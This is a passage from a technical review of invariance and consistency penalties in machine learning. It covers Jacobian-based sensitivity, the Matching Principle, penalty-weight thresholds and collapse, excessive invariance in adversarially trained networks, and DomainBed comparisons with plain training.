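where the maximum is over all allowed copies. If every image is classified correctly with a margin of at least 0.5 and the average largest distance is 0.04, at most 8% of the images can be vulnerable. In the example with 0.51 and 0.49, the margin is only 0.02, so the right-hand side is at least 1. Small distances between pairs therefore do limit robust error, but only for a network that is also confident in its correct answers. For a finite set of models, adding φ extends this result to new images.

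Wang and colleagues also give a version for training on only two extreme alterations, such as rotations of 0 and 60 degrees. It assumes that no two allowed alterations produce sets of outputs further apart than these extremes do, and it keeps the undivided sum and A6.

### The causal reading

Liu and colleagues offer a causal account of what the methods have in common. They divide the features of an image into causal features C, such as a turtle's shell and feet, and other features C̃, such as the background. Both affect the pixels, but only C determines the label. Some unobserved factor, such as where the photographs come from, links C and C̃, so the background predicts the label without causing it. On this view, all the penalties are meant to make the network's prediction independent of C̃. An altered copy of an image changes C̃ while preserving C, and a domain label roughly indicates C̃.

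This account fits pairs better than it fits domains, because domains may also differ in C. For example, two hospitals may differ in C if one treats sicker patients. Forcing their features to match would then remove some of the information that determines the diagnosis.

The data alone cannot determine which features belong to C̃. Liu and colleagues point out that a model given only images and labels cannot distinguish their causal graph from one in which the background influences the label directly, as could happen if annotators glanced at the water before writing "turtle". Developers need outside knowledge to choose between the two graphs, and they use it when they decide which alterations to make or which domains to compare.

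The shared equations do not show how well a method will work. Adversarial logit pairing and TRADES both penalise the difference between an image and its attacked copy, but longer attacks defeated the released logit-pairing model and hardly affected TRADES. Liu and colleagues wrote a similar equation for methods that explain a network's predictions, and they concede that it gives less mathematical guidance than the others. Because these equations allow many choices of distance, search and comparison, a single equation can describe methods that work for different reasons.

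## How the penalties reduce a network's sensitivity

The risk bounds explain why a small discrepancy can limit an error. A second explanation is that, when the changes to the input are small, many of the penalties reduce the same quantity, the rate at which the network's representation changes with the input.

### From a squared distance to the Jacobian

Let φ(x) be the network's representation of an input x, and let Δ be a small change to x that preserves the label. The **Jacobian** J at x is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each input value. Each entry is the rate at which that feature changes with that input value. The squared-distance consistency loss simplifies in three steps.

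1. To first order, φ(x + Δ) − φ(x) ≈ JΔ.
2. The squared length of JΔ is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ. This equals Tr(JᵀJΔΔᵀ), where the trace Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries.
3. Averaging over the changes replaces ΔΔᵀ with Σ = E[ΔΔᵀ], which gives

Tr(JᵀJΣ)

The third step assumes that the changes have the same distribution for every input. Each diagonal entry of Σ is the average squared change in one input value, and the off-diagonal entries show which values change together.

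The loss penalises slopes only in the directions in which the altered copies differ from the originals. For example, a network with one feature, 3x₁ + x₂, has J = (3, 1). If the copies differ from the originals by ±0.1 in x₁, the first diagonal entry of Σ is 0.01, the rest are zero, and the trace is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. This matches the square of the feature's change, ±0.3. If the copies differ by ±0.1 in x₂ instead, the trace is only 0.01, because the steep slope along x₁ adds nothing to it.

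Adding random noise of variance σ² to every input value gives Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, so the trace is σ² times the sum of all squared slopes. *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues, 2018) derives this for a simplified Π-model that adds noise to one of the two copies. If the network is linear, J is its weight matrix, and the consistency loss is the same as weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. For crops and shifts, the paper replaces I with a matrix that keeps only the directions in which one natural image can turn into another.

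A worst-case search penalizes the maximum of ‖JΔ‖² instead of its average. Among all changes Δ of length ε, that maximum is ε² times the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ. If the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, random noise gives a penalty of 10σ² and the search gives 9ε². The search therefore penalizes only the steepest direction until another becomes steeper, so its Σ differs between images and changes during training.

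### Tangent vectors, noise and augmentation

Researchers had used penalties of this kind long before the methods in the earlier sections. Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991), in *Tangent Prop*, wanted a network to recognise handwritten digits despite small shifts and rotations. They rotate an image by a tiny angle, subtract the original and divide by the angle. The result is a **tangent vector** t, the direction in which the pixels start to move as the digit turns. The penalty is

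μ Σᵢ ‖J tᵢ‖²

with one tangent vector for each kind of distortion and μ as the penalty weight. (Here Σᵢ is an ordinary sum.) This is the trace above, with the sum of the matrices tᵢtᵢᵀ in place of E[ΔΔᵀ]. Two tangent vectors also protect against combinations of the two distortions. If the output doesn't respond to a small horizontal shift or a small vertical one, it doesn't respond to a small diagonal one either.

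Simard and colleagues objected to the alternative, training on distorted copies, because the copies are so similar to the originals that each adds little information. On a toy problem with one input, a network trained with their penalty settled after 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 for one trained on copies. They also pointed out that the penalty weight μ can be very large, whereas the distortions have to stay small to preserve the right answer.

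Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that training on noisy copies has nearly the same effect, even with no penalty in the loss. Suppose a network with one input and one output y(x) trains on squared error with target t, and the developers add noise ξ with mean zero and small variance η². Expanding y to second order and averaging over the noise gives

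average of (y(x + ξ) − t)² ≈ (y − t)² + η² [(y′)² + (y − t) y″]

The term (y′)² is the Jacobian penalty. The last term involves the curvature y″ and can be negative, but Bishop shows that it is negligible at the minimum. The best output at x is the average of the targets there, plus a correction of order η². The average of y − t is therefore also of order η², and the last term multiplies it by another η², making the term of order η⁴. The remaining penalty, on the squared derivatives of the fitted function, is a form of **Tikhonov regularisation**. The argument requires small noise, plentiful data and a network flexible enough to reach the best output.

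With cross-entropy, the noise penalises (y′)²/(y(1 − y)) instead. If a sigmoid turns the logit a into the probability y, this penalty equals y(1 − y)(a′)². The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when y = 0.5 and about 0.01 when y = 0.99, so noise mainly flattens the logit around inputs the network is unsure about.

Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, extend the analysis from noise to other alterations, for a linear classifier on fixed features. They split the average loss over the copies of an image into two parts:

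average loss ≈ loss at the average output + ½ ℓ″ × variance of the outputs

where ℓ″ is the second derivative of the loss. Suppose the target is 1 and two copies get the outputs 0.6 and 1.0. The average squared error is (0.16 + 0)/2 = 0.08. The average output, 0.8, has an error of 0.04, the variance is 0.04, and ℓ″ is 2, so the right-hand side is also 0.08. For squared and logistic loss, ℓ″ doesn't depend on the label, so the variance term works as a consistency loss.

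Training on labelled copies therefore already includes a consistency loss, at least for small alterations. This may be why most of the improvement in AugMix and in Wang and colleagues' comparison came from the copies rather than the explicit penalty.

Dao and colleagues also tried the approximation in a small convolutional network with rotated images. They ran all the copies through the first few layers, averaged their features and passed only the average to the remaining layers. In one case, this cut computation by 30% and kept 92% of the accuracy gained from augmentation. Applying the approximation at the first layer, which corresponds to TangentProp, could give accuracy about as low as training without augmentation. Even a modest rotation changes many pixels a great deal, perhaps too much for an expansion that assumes small changes.

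### The Matching Principle

All these methods penalise sensitivity in some set of directions, which may differ from the directions in which the data change once the model is in use. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, therefore distinguishes two matrices. Σ_task is the average of ΔΔᵀ over the changes at deployment, and Σ′ is the matrix that the penalty uses in training:

task loss + λ · average of Tr(JᵀJΣ′)

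The **drift** is the average squared movement of the representation under the deployment changes, approximately Tr(JᵀJΣ_task). The Matching Principle is that Σ′ must cover every direction in which Σ_task moves the input. Otherwise, some drift can remain no matter how large λ is.

Rajput proves this for a linear model. Let v be the weights that the task loss alone would choose, and let the task loss be ½‖w − v‖². Adding λwᵀΣ′w and setting the derivative to zero gives w − v + 2λΣ′w = 0, so

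w = (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹ v

and the drift is wᵀΣ_task w. Each weight along an axis with penalty strength m shrinks by a factor of 1 + 2λm, and a weight on an unpenalised axis stays where it was.

Suppose there are two inputs and v = (1, 1). The nuisance changes only the first input, with an average squared change of 1, so the drift is the square of the first weight. The table compares three penalties with λ = 1 and a trace of 2.

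| Penalty | Strength on each axis | First weight | Drift | Second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matched | 2 and 0 | 1/5 | 1/25 | 1 |
| Spread evenly | 1 and 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Wrong axis | 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |

Raising λ to 10 lowers the drift to 1/1,681 with the matched penalty and 1/441 with the even penalty, but leaves it at 1 with the penalty on the wrong axis. Some drift also remains when the penalty only partly overlaps the nuisance. For example, if the nuisance and v both lie along the diagonal and the penalty covers only the first axis, at least a quarter of the original drift remains however large λ is.

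Rajput concludes that developers who don't know the deployment directions should spread the penalty evenly, as random noise does, because an even penalty covers every direction. As λ grows, the drift under any two penalties that cover all the directions differs only by a constant factor. This factor approaches 4 in the example, but in general, with a fixed trace and a single nuisance direction, it is the square of the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so an even penalty with trace 2 and λ = 1 would reduce the drift by only 0.3%. Reducing the drift to 1/9 would take a λ of 1,536, which would also shrink every useful weight to a third. The drift doesn't measure this shrinkage, as the last column of the table shows.

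### What each method penalises

Rajput classifies familiar methods by the object they penalise, while noting that researchers seldom check whether it covers the deployment changes.

| Method | What it penalises | How it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Covariance of the changes that the alterations make | Deployment brings changes of another kind |
| Adversarial training | Average ΔΔᵀ of the attacks found in training | Deployment changes differ from attacks |
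| Jacobian penalty or virtual adversarial training | All directions equally, or a few local ones | The few local directions leave others uncovered |
| CORAL | Difference between the two domains' covariances | This is not the covariance of paired changes |
| IRM | Differences in how features relate to the label | It addresses another kind of shift |

The entry for CORAL needs explaining. Imagine that each source input S has a partner S + Δ in the target domain. The difference between the two covariance matrices is

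Cov(S + Δ) − Cov(S) = Cov(Δ) + Cov(S, Δ) + Cov(Δ, S)

This difference equals E[ΔΔᵀ] if the change averages zero and is uncorrelated with S, but not in general. Suppose an input value is −1 for half the source images and 1 for the rest, and its sign flips in the target. Its variance is 1 in both domains, so the difference is zero. But the value changes by 2 or −2 in every image, so the average squared change is 4. CORAL cannot detect this change because it has no paired images to compare.

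### Rajput's experiments

Rajput compared training with a penalty to ordinary training on 15 measures from tasks such as image classification, speech recognition and molecular property prediction, and the penalized training did better on all 15. This is weaker support for the theory than it sounds, because the kind of penalty varied from task to task and several measures came from the same task.

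Experiments that also included other directions test the theory more directly. The first two rows of the table use clothing images with artificial noise in 16 known directions. Rajput imposed the chosen directions as a hard constraint in the first row and trained with the penalty in the second. Higher values are better except in the two rows marked as errors.

| Task | No penalty | Matched | Spread evenly | Wrong directions |
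|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, hard constraint | 39.9% | 75.8% | 65.5% | 44.1% |
| Clothing, trained penalty | 44.0% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Activity from sensors, strongest disturbance | 27.9% | 41.0% | 40.8% | 34.9% |
| Depth from photographs (error) | 0.242 | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.211 |
| Speech recognition (word error rate) | 23.3% | 14.6% | – | 14.0% |
| Body pose with heavy occlusion | 34.0% | 33.5% | 28.0% | – |

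The first row has the predicted order, but the second does not. In the linear model, a penalty on the wrong directions leaves the drift along the true noise directions unchanged. Here it cut that drift to 19% of its original value, slightly lower than the 21% reached with the matched penalty. Rajput found that the wrong-direction penalty remained competitive up to λ = 128. Penalising some directions in a deep network evidently reduces sensitivity in others too.

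The other rows have complications too. In the depth experiment, all the penalised networks trained on the same altered lighting, and the penalties' different directions hardly mattered. In speech recognition, a second run of ordinary training on the same data reached an error rate of 13.9%, so the improvement may not have come from the penalty. Heavy occlusion removes part of the picture rather than adding a small change to it, and the even penalty did worse than no penalty.

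Outside the artificial-noise experiments, the best evidence for matching the penalty to the parts of the input that change comes from a program that detects duplicated code. When Rajput renamed the variables, the program kept 83.0% of its original accuracy with ordinary training, 93.8% with a penalty on the variable names, and 73.8% with a penalty on the parts that carry the meaning. In this test, the developer knew exactly which parts of the input would change. Each figure comes from a single training run.

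Lower drift didn't always mean higher accuracy. On chest X-rays, an even penalty reduced the drift in the last layer from 22.5 to 9.7, and virtual adversarial training reduced it only to 13.4. But accuracy under the worst shift was 69.2% with the even penalty and 81.7% with virtual adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Rajput penalised the main directions of PGD attacks. Drift in those directions fell from 5.02 to 0.93, yet accuracy under attack was 16.6%, compared with 22.2% for ordinary training and 44.6% for adversarial training. The 16.6% and 22.2% figures have margins of error of about six points, so the penalty may not have lowered accuracy under attack, but there is no sign that it helped. It did raise accuracy on images with random noise from 50.2% to 73.8%.

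### Estimating the directions

Developers rarely know Σ_task and have to estimate it from examples of the changes. A follow-up, *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?* (Rajput, 2026), proposed a rule for deciding when the estimate is good enough. The **trust ratio** is

τ = ε/γ

where ε is a bound on the error of the estimated matrix, and γ is the gap between the smallest eigenvalue among the directions to be matched and the largest among the rest. Suppose the average squared changes along two axes are 1 and 0.9, and each estimate may be off by 0.1. The estimates could then be 0.9 and 1, and the developer would match the wrong axis. Here τ = 0.1/0.1 = 1. If the true values were 1 and 0.1, the same error could not reverse the order, and τ would be 0.11.

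For the linear model with weights that lie within the true directions, Rajput proves that matching the estimated directions instead of the true ones changes the drift by at most a constant times τ² when τ is below ½. The proposed rule is to match the estimated directions when τ is small, spread the penalty evenly when τ is large, and blend the two in between.

The rule is less rigorous than the theorem. On real data, the provable value of ε was so large that the rule would never have matched, so Rajput used a smaller practical estimate. He chose the cut-offs, 1 and 8, using part of the clothing data. The rule therefore matches at values of τ up to 1, beyond the range that the theorem covers.

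In these experiments, matching meant removing the estimated directions from the features before training a simple classifier. This worked better than leaving the features unaltered in all six settings with rotated clothing images and in three of four with photographs of office objects from two sources, but it hurt in all six with activity-sensor data. The rule mostly avoided this damage, beating constant matching in all six of those settings, but it beat unaltered features in only three.

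Rajput attributes the sensor result to nuisance directions that also carried information about the activity. This overlap would do harm even if the directions were estimated perfectly. τ measures only the estimation error, so a small τ would not rule out the same failure on other data. When the rule called for no matching, it left the features unchanged, so the experiments on real data didn't test the advice to spread the penalty evenly.

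### Large changes and changed labels

The theorems cover linear models with a fixed final layer. Rajput extends the result for even penalties to networks whose Jacobian hardly varies between inputs, and lists the general case of matched penalties in deep networks as an open problem.

The expansion also fails for large changes. The feature φ(x) = x² has slope 2 at x = 1. For changes of ±0.1, the predicted average squared movement is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, and the true value is 0.0401. For changes of ±2, the prediction is 16 and the true value is 32, because the slope changes over that distance. Rotating a photograph by 60 degrees or replacing the sea with sand changes many pixels by large amounts. A consistency loss can still compare the two outputs in such cases, but the Jacobian at the original photograph predicts their difference poorly.

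The penalty also depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature and doubling the next layer's weights leaves all predictions unchanged but cuts Tr(JᵀJΣ) to a quarter. Drift can therefore be compared between networks only if it is measured relative to the size of each network's features.

Rajput's theory excludes changes that alter the label, such as a swap from sea to sand when the task is to identify habitats. Penalizing sensitivity to such a change removes the information the classifier needs, and the problem can't be detected from Σ because Σ contains no labels.

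## The penalty weight, collapse and excessive invariance

Even a penalty on the right directions can do damage if its weight λ is too large. When λ is very small, the network trains almost as if there were no penalty. As λ rises, the network stops relying on features that differ a lot between copies or domains, which is the intended effect. At higher values, it also loses useful features that differ only a little. If λ rises further still, the network collapses and gives every input the same representation.

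### When collapse lowers the loss

A collapsed classifier for ten equally common classes does best by giving each class a probability of 0.1, so its task loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and its penalty is zero. Suppose a useful network has a task loss of 0.30 and a discrepancy of 0.05. Its total loss is 0.30 + 0.05λ, so the collapsed network has the lower total loss when λ is above 40, although training may produce an intermediate network that keeps a few features.

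The task loss is therefore what prevents collapse, and it offers little protection early in training, when it is close to 2.30 anyway. This is why many developers raise λ gradually. DANN uses

λ(p) = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the completed fraction of training. Ganin and colleagues did not tune this schedule, and they applied it only to the feature extractor. The domain classifier trained at full strength from the start. *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes trials of several schedules that ended with the choice of λ = p². That gives only 0.25 at the halfway point, when DANN's original schedule has almost reached 1. The choice can matter a great deal. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) warns that an unsuitable schedule, or a domain classifier of the wrong size, can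 make DANN worse than training on the source alone.

A teacher copy also helps. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains that the Π-model's target can change rapidly during training, while a teacher built from an average of past weights gives a steadier one. But this only slows a collapse, because if the student stays collapsed for long enough, the teacher's weights converge to the student's and the penalty is zero again.

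In training, collapse appears as a penalty near zero together with a task loss that stays at or returns to the level of random guessing. The penalty alone is not enough to diagnose collapse. In DANN, for example, the domain loss is about 0.69 (ln 2) both when the domains match well and when the features contain no information.

In *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, Kharuk (2026) trained networks to estimate the energy of simulated cosmic-ray showers, with five runs per setting. He checks the error on labelled source data and rejects a penalty weight λ if more than 30% of its runs have over three times the error of a network without adaptation. This catches a full collapse, but it can miss the loss of features that matter mainly in the target domain.

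### A theory of which features disappear

Wang, He and Cui explain the effect of λ using Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions. A heated magnet loses all its magnetisation at a critical temperature. Landau wrote the magnet's energy near that temperature as a sum of even powers of the magnetisation. The sign of the quadratic term determines whether any magnetisation remains. In the analogy, the weight on a feature corresponds to the magnetisation and λ corresponds to the temperature.

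Their simplest model has one feature x and two weights, and it predicts wθx. Its loss without a penalty is

constant − a·wθ + ½m(wθ)² + ½μ(w² + θ²)

Here a is the signal (how strongly the feature predicts the label), m is the curvature of the task loss, and μ is the strength of weight decay. A quadratic penalty adds ½λγw², where the sensitivity γ measures how much the feature varies between domains. A quartic penalty adds ½λγ(wθ)², which contains a product of four weights.

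With the quadratic penalty, and with θ at its best value for each w, the loss near w = 0 is

constant + ½γ(λ − λ_c)w² + ¼uw⁴, where λ_c = (a²/μ − μ)/γ

and u is positive. Below λ_c, moving w away from zero lowers the loss, so the network learns the feature. Above λ_c, the minimum is at zero and the feature disappears. The final strength of the feature, β = wθ, is

|β| = max(|a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ)), 0) / (m + λ₄γ)

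where λ₂ and λ₄ are the weights of the quadratic and quartic penalties.

With a = 1, μ = 0.2 and m = 1, the quadratic penalty removes a shortcut of sensitivity γ = 1 at λ = (1/0.2 − 0.2)/1 = 4.8 and a stable feature of sensitivity γ = 0.1 at λ = 48. Any λ between these values keeps only the stable feature. The table gives the strength of both features under each penalty alone.

| λ | Quadratic: shortcut | Quadratic: stable | Quartic: shortcut | Quartic: stable |
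|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The quartic penalty never removes the shortcut, because it only enlarges the denominator. The quadratic penalty removes the shortcut but also shrinks the stable feature well before λ reaches 48, so the best λ is just above 4.8.

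There may be no suitable λ. If the stable feature had a signal of only 0.3, it would vanish at λ = 2.5, before the shortcut does. The thresholds also depend on weight decay. With μ = 0.02, the shortcut would last until λ ≈ 50. Without weight decay there is no finite threshold, because the network can lower the penalty without changing any prediction by shrinking w and enlarging θ.

### Quadratic and quartic penalties

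Wang, He and Cui classify a real penalty by expanding it for small weights. If the representation is wx, the squared difference between two domains' means is proportional to w², and the squared difference between their variances is proportional to w⁴. When w is close to zero, a quartic penalty is far smaller than a quadratic one and cannot push the weight all the way to zero.

| Penalty | Leading term | Predicted effect on a shortcut as λ rises |
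|---|---|---|
| MMD on means only | Quadratic | Disappears at a finite λ |
| CORAL on means and covariances | Quadratic | Disappears at a finite λ |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | Quadratic, if the domain means differ | Disappears, though higher-order terms alter the path |
| CORAL on covariances only | Quartic | Shrinks gradually |
| Fishr | Quartic | Shrinks gradually |
| V-REx | Quartic, if all domains have the same loss when the network ignores the feature | Shrinks gradually |
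| IRM | Quartic, with a negative sixth-order term | May shrink unevenly, with sudden drops |

The original Deep CORAL compares only covariances, so it belongs with the quartic penalties. DANN has no fixed place in the table because its effect depends on the current state of the domain classifier. The theory predicts that DANN training will be unstable, with large differences between runs.

The formulas for the thresholds and feature strengths are exact only for the two-weight model with squared loss. Wang, He and Cui measured the thresholds of quadratic penalties in that model and found that the thresholds followed the predictions, although 24 of the 52 settings gave too few usable points. In small networks with one to three hidden layers, the two kinds of penalty still differed as predicted, but the values of λ at which features disappeared changed.

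Small datasets made the penalties less selective. The stable feature had the same mean in every domain, but sample means differ by chance. Under mean matching, the stable feature's measured sensitivity averaged 0.029 with 256 examples per domain and 0.0005 with 8,192. At λ = 100, the penalty adds about 2.9 to the feature's weight decay of 0.2 with the smaller sample, but only 0.05 with the larger one.

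Their most realistic test used handwritten digits. The network had to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and a bright marker in the corner also predicted the label, but this correlation was reversed in the test domains. The test score is the chance that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Because the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, a network that used only the digit could reach about 0.75. The digit score uses the correct labels and averages out the marker's effect. The marker response is measured relative to training with no penalty.

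| Images in the four training domains | Penalty | λ | Marker response | Digit score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | None | 0 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Identical | MMD on means | 10⁶ | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Identical | V-REx | 3 × 10⁴ | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Identical | Fishr | 3 × 10⁷ | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different | None | 0 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx | 10³ | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
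| Different | Fishr | 10⁷ | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When all domains contained the same digit images, several penalties removed nearly all reliance on the marker and kept the digit. V-REx and Fishr were among them even though they are quartic, so the remaining reliance can be too small to matter in practice. At still larger λ, MMD on means lost the digit information or collapsed. When the domains contained different images, reliance on the marker and reliance on the digit faded over much the same range of λ, and the test score stayed far below 0.75. Those domains also had only a quarter as many images each, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of different images from the effect of fewer images. The second result is still the better guide to practice, because real domains do not share identical images.

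The values of λ in the table range from a thousand to 30 million, so a good value for one penalty doesn't indicate a good value for another.

### Invariance to changes that matter

A network can also become too invariant, while still classifying its test set well, when the penalty covers changes that alter the right answer. For example, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9, and mirroring a b makes it a d.

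Suppose developers pair each image of a 6 or 9 with its upside-down copy, which looks like the other digit, and the network gives the right digit a probability of s and the other digit 1 − s. The squared distance between the two predictions in a pair is 2(2s − 1)², so training with penalty weight λ minimises −ln s + 2λ(2s − 1)². Up to λ = 1/8, the best s is 1 and the penalty does no harm. The best s falls to 0.60 at λ = 1 and 0.51 at λ = 10. The right digit is still more probable, so accuracy need not fall, but a slight disturbance could now change the answer. Limiting rotations to 60 degrees, as Wang and colleagues did in 2022, avoids this problem.

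Such errors also occur without a penalty. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found that the class content of almost any image in MNIST or ImageNet could be changed without changing a network's hidden activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that training networks to resist small input changes makes them more vulnerable to this kind of error.

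Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the effect with human judges. They define an **invariance-based adversarial example** as a small change to an input that alters the right answer but not the network's prediction. To make one from an MNIST digit, they found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within a set limit. They made 100 examples this way for each type of limit, and one researcher altered 50 more digits by hand. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered.

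An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new digit. The last two columns show how often each network agreed with the judges on images whose label had changed. The robust network had trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Allowed change | Successful attacks | Ordinary network agrees | Robust network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
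| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The robust network agreed with people less often in every row. The second row is the only one within the range the network was trained for, but its percentages are based on few images.

A second network had a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the test set under changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the judges on only 63%. On the 50 handmade ones, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the label never changes within the allowed range. At least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label for 88% of the handmade digits.

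Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because MNIST contains few images that lie between two digits. A network can rely on cues such as the number of bright pixels, which helps identify an 8 in this dataset and hardly changes under attack. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on digits that they rotated, shifted and attacked. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

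Choosing a smaller limit only partly solves the problem. The same pixel distance can separate two pictures of one object or pictures of two different objects, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task. On MNIST, even networks trained against changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable than undefended ones. There is less evidence for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 32/255 turned CIFAR-10 images into other classes, but the usual limit is only 8/255. Developers can check their own alterations as this study did, by asking people to label a sample of the altered copies.

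### Choosing λ without target labels

Developers cannot use the Landau thresholds to set λ in advance, because they rarely know γ. Wang, He and Cui acknowledge that a finite number of training domains does not determine γ without further assumptions. Developers therefore have to train with several values of λ and choose between the results. Many researchers have made this choice look easier than it is by using target labels, which the method is supposed to do without. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) points out that most papers on adaptation choose their models this way.

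Accuracy on held-out source data, the obvious substitute, tends to favour a λ that is too small, because a shortcut still works on that data. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) calls source error a highly biased estimate of target error when the domains are far apart. Another criterion is how well the domains match, and *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) includes MMD and CORAL among the possible measures. But using the penalty itself to choose λ is circular, since a larger λ will usually lower the penalty, and a collapsed network would score perfectly.

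If unlabelled target data exist, agreement between models is a more promising way to choose λ. Kharuk trained models from different random starts and compared the energy distributions they predicted for the target data. At λ near zero the models agree, because the penalty has little effect. As λ rises, they first diverge, then agree again once adaptation works, and finally diverge as training becomes unstable. His rule picks the λ with the best agreement after the first divergence. In every case he studied, the resulting error was within 25% of the best achievable, but all of these cases came from one simulated detector, which he also used to develop the rule.

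In the same experiments, Kharuk also tested whether a single network's predictions stayed the same under harmless changes to the input. The more stable networks tended to have larger errors. A low consistency loss on target data is therefore a poor reason to choose a λ, since a network can be consistently wrong.

Two other studies support using agreement between different models to choose among them. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) combined the predictions of models selected using several label-free criteria, and used the result in place of the missing labels. In their paper, *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, this method chose better models than the individual criteria did over seven transfers between sets of brain scans or chest X-rays. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), comparison with an ensemble's predictions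 was a much better guide than source accuracy on one dataset of wildlife photographs, but only slightly better for a transfer from photographs to sketches. Agreement will not reveal an error that all the models share.

In domain generalisation, there are no target data. Developers can train on all but one of the training domains, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain. This resembles the real task more closely than testing on held-out data from familiar domains, but Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, found no reliable benefit from it. He developed a selection rule on two image benchmarks and fixed it before testing it on two others. The rule kept the 16 of 64 settings with the best ordinary validation accuracy, then chose the one with the highest and most even accuracy across the left-out domains.

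Over 14 target domains, the rule gained an average of 0.097 percentage points over ordinary validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better in five domains and worse in nine, with differences ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. Zaveri tuned settings such as the learning rate and dropout, with no alignment penalty in the loss. Leaving out domains might help more when tuning λ, because ordinary validation favors models that use the shortcuts the penalty is meant to remove, but he did not test this.

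## Measured gains over plain training

A poorly chosen λ can hide a penalty's benefit, and generous tuning can make an ineffective penalty appear to help. If researchers try fifty settings of their own method but copy the baseline's score from an older paper, their method will often score higher even if its penalty does nothing. Since 2020, several groups have therefore compared the penalties with plain training under equal conditions. Plain training here minimises only the task loss on the pooled data of all training domains.

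### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets with common rules for testing methods. Two datasets contain handwritten digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet show the same kinds of object in different styles. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and TerraIncognita contains pictures of animals taken by automatic cameras at different sites.

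1. Hide one domain and train on the rest, with the same network and image alterations for every method.
2. Train 20 models with randomly drawn settings, including λ where the method has one.
3. Choose one of the 20 by a fixed selection rule and measure its accuracy on the hidden domain.
4. Do the same for every other domain, then repeat the whole study twice with new random choices.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and compared three rules for choosing among them. The first picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out one training domain at a time. The third, the oracle rule, uses labels from the hidden domain. Developers wouldn't have those labels, so this rule only indicates what better selection could achieve. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets.

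| Method | Training-domain images | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL (means and covariances) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat plain training by more than one point under any rule. The largest lead, MMD's 0.9 points in the middle column, comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. Over the other six datasets, MMD is about a third of a point behind plain training.

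Plain training beat the best published results on the four datasets where the two were compared. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who made the comparison, suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explain most of the improvement. The penalties in earlier papers may therefore still have improved on the baselines of the time.

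DomainBed's datasets are somewhat artificial, since someone who needs to classify cartoons can usually label a few for training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) presents ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue slides from different hospitals. Accuracy dropped substantially in the new domains, and training with existing methods such as CORAL and IRM did not close the gap.

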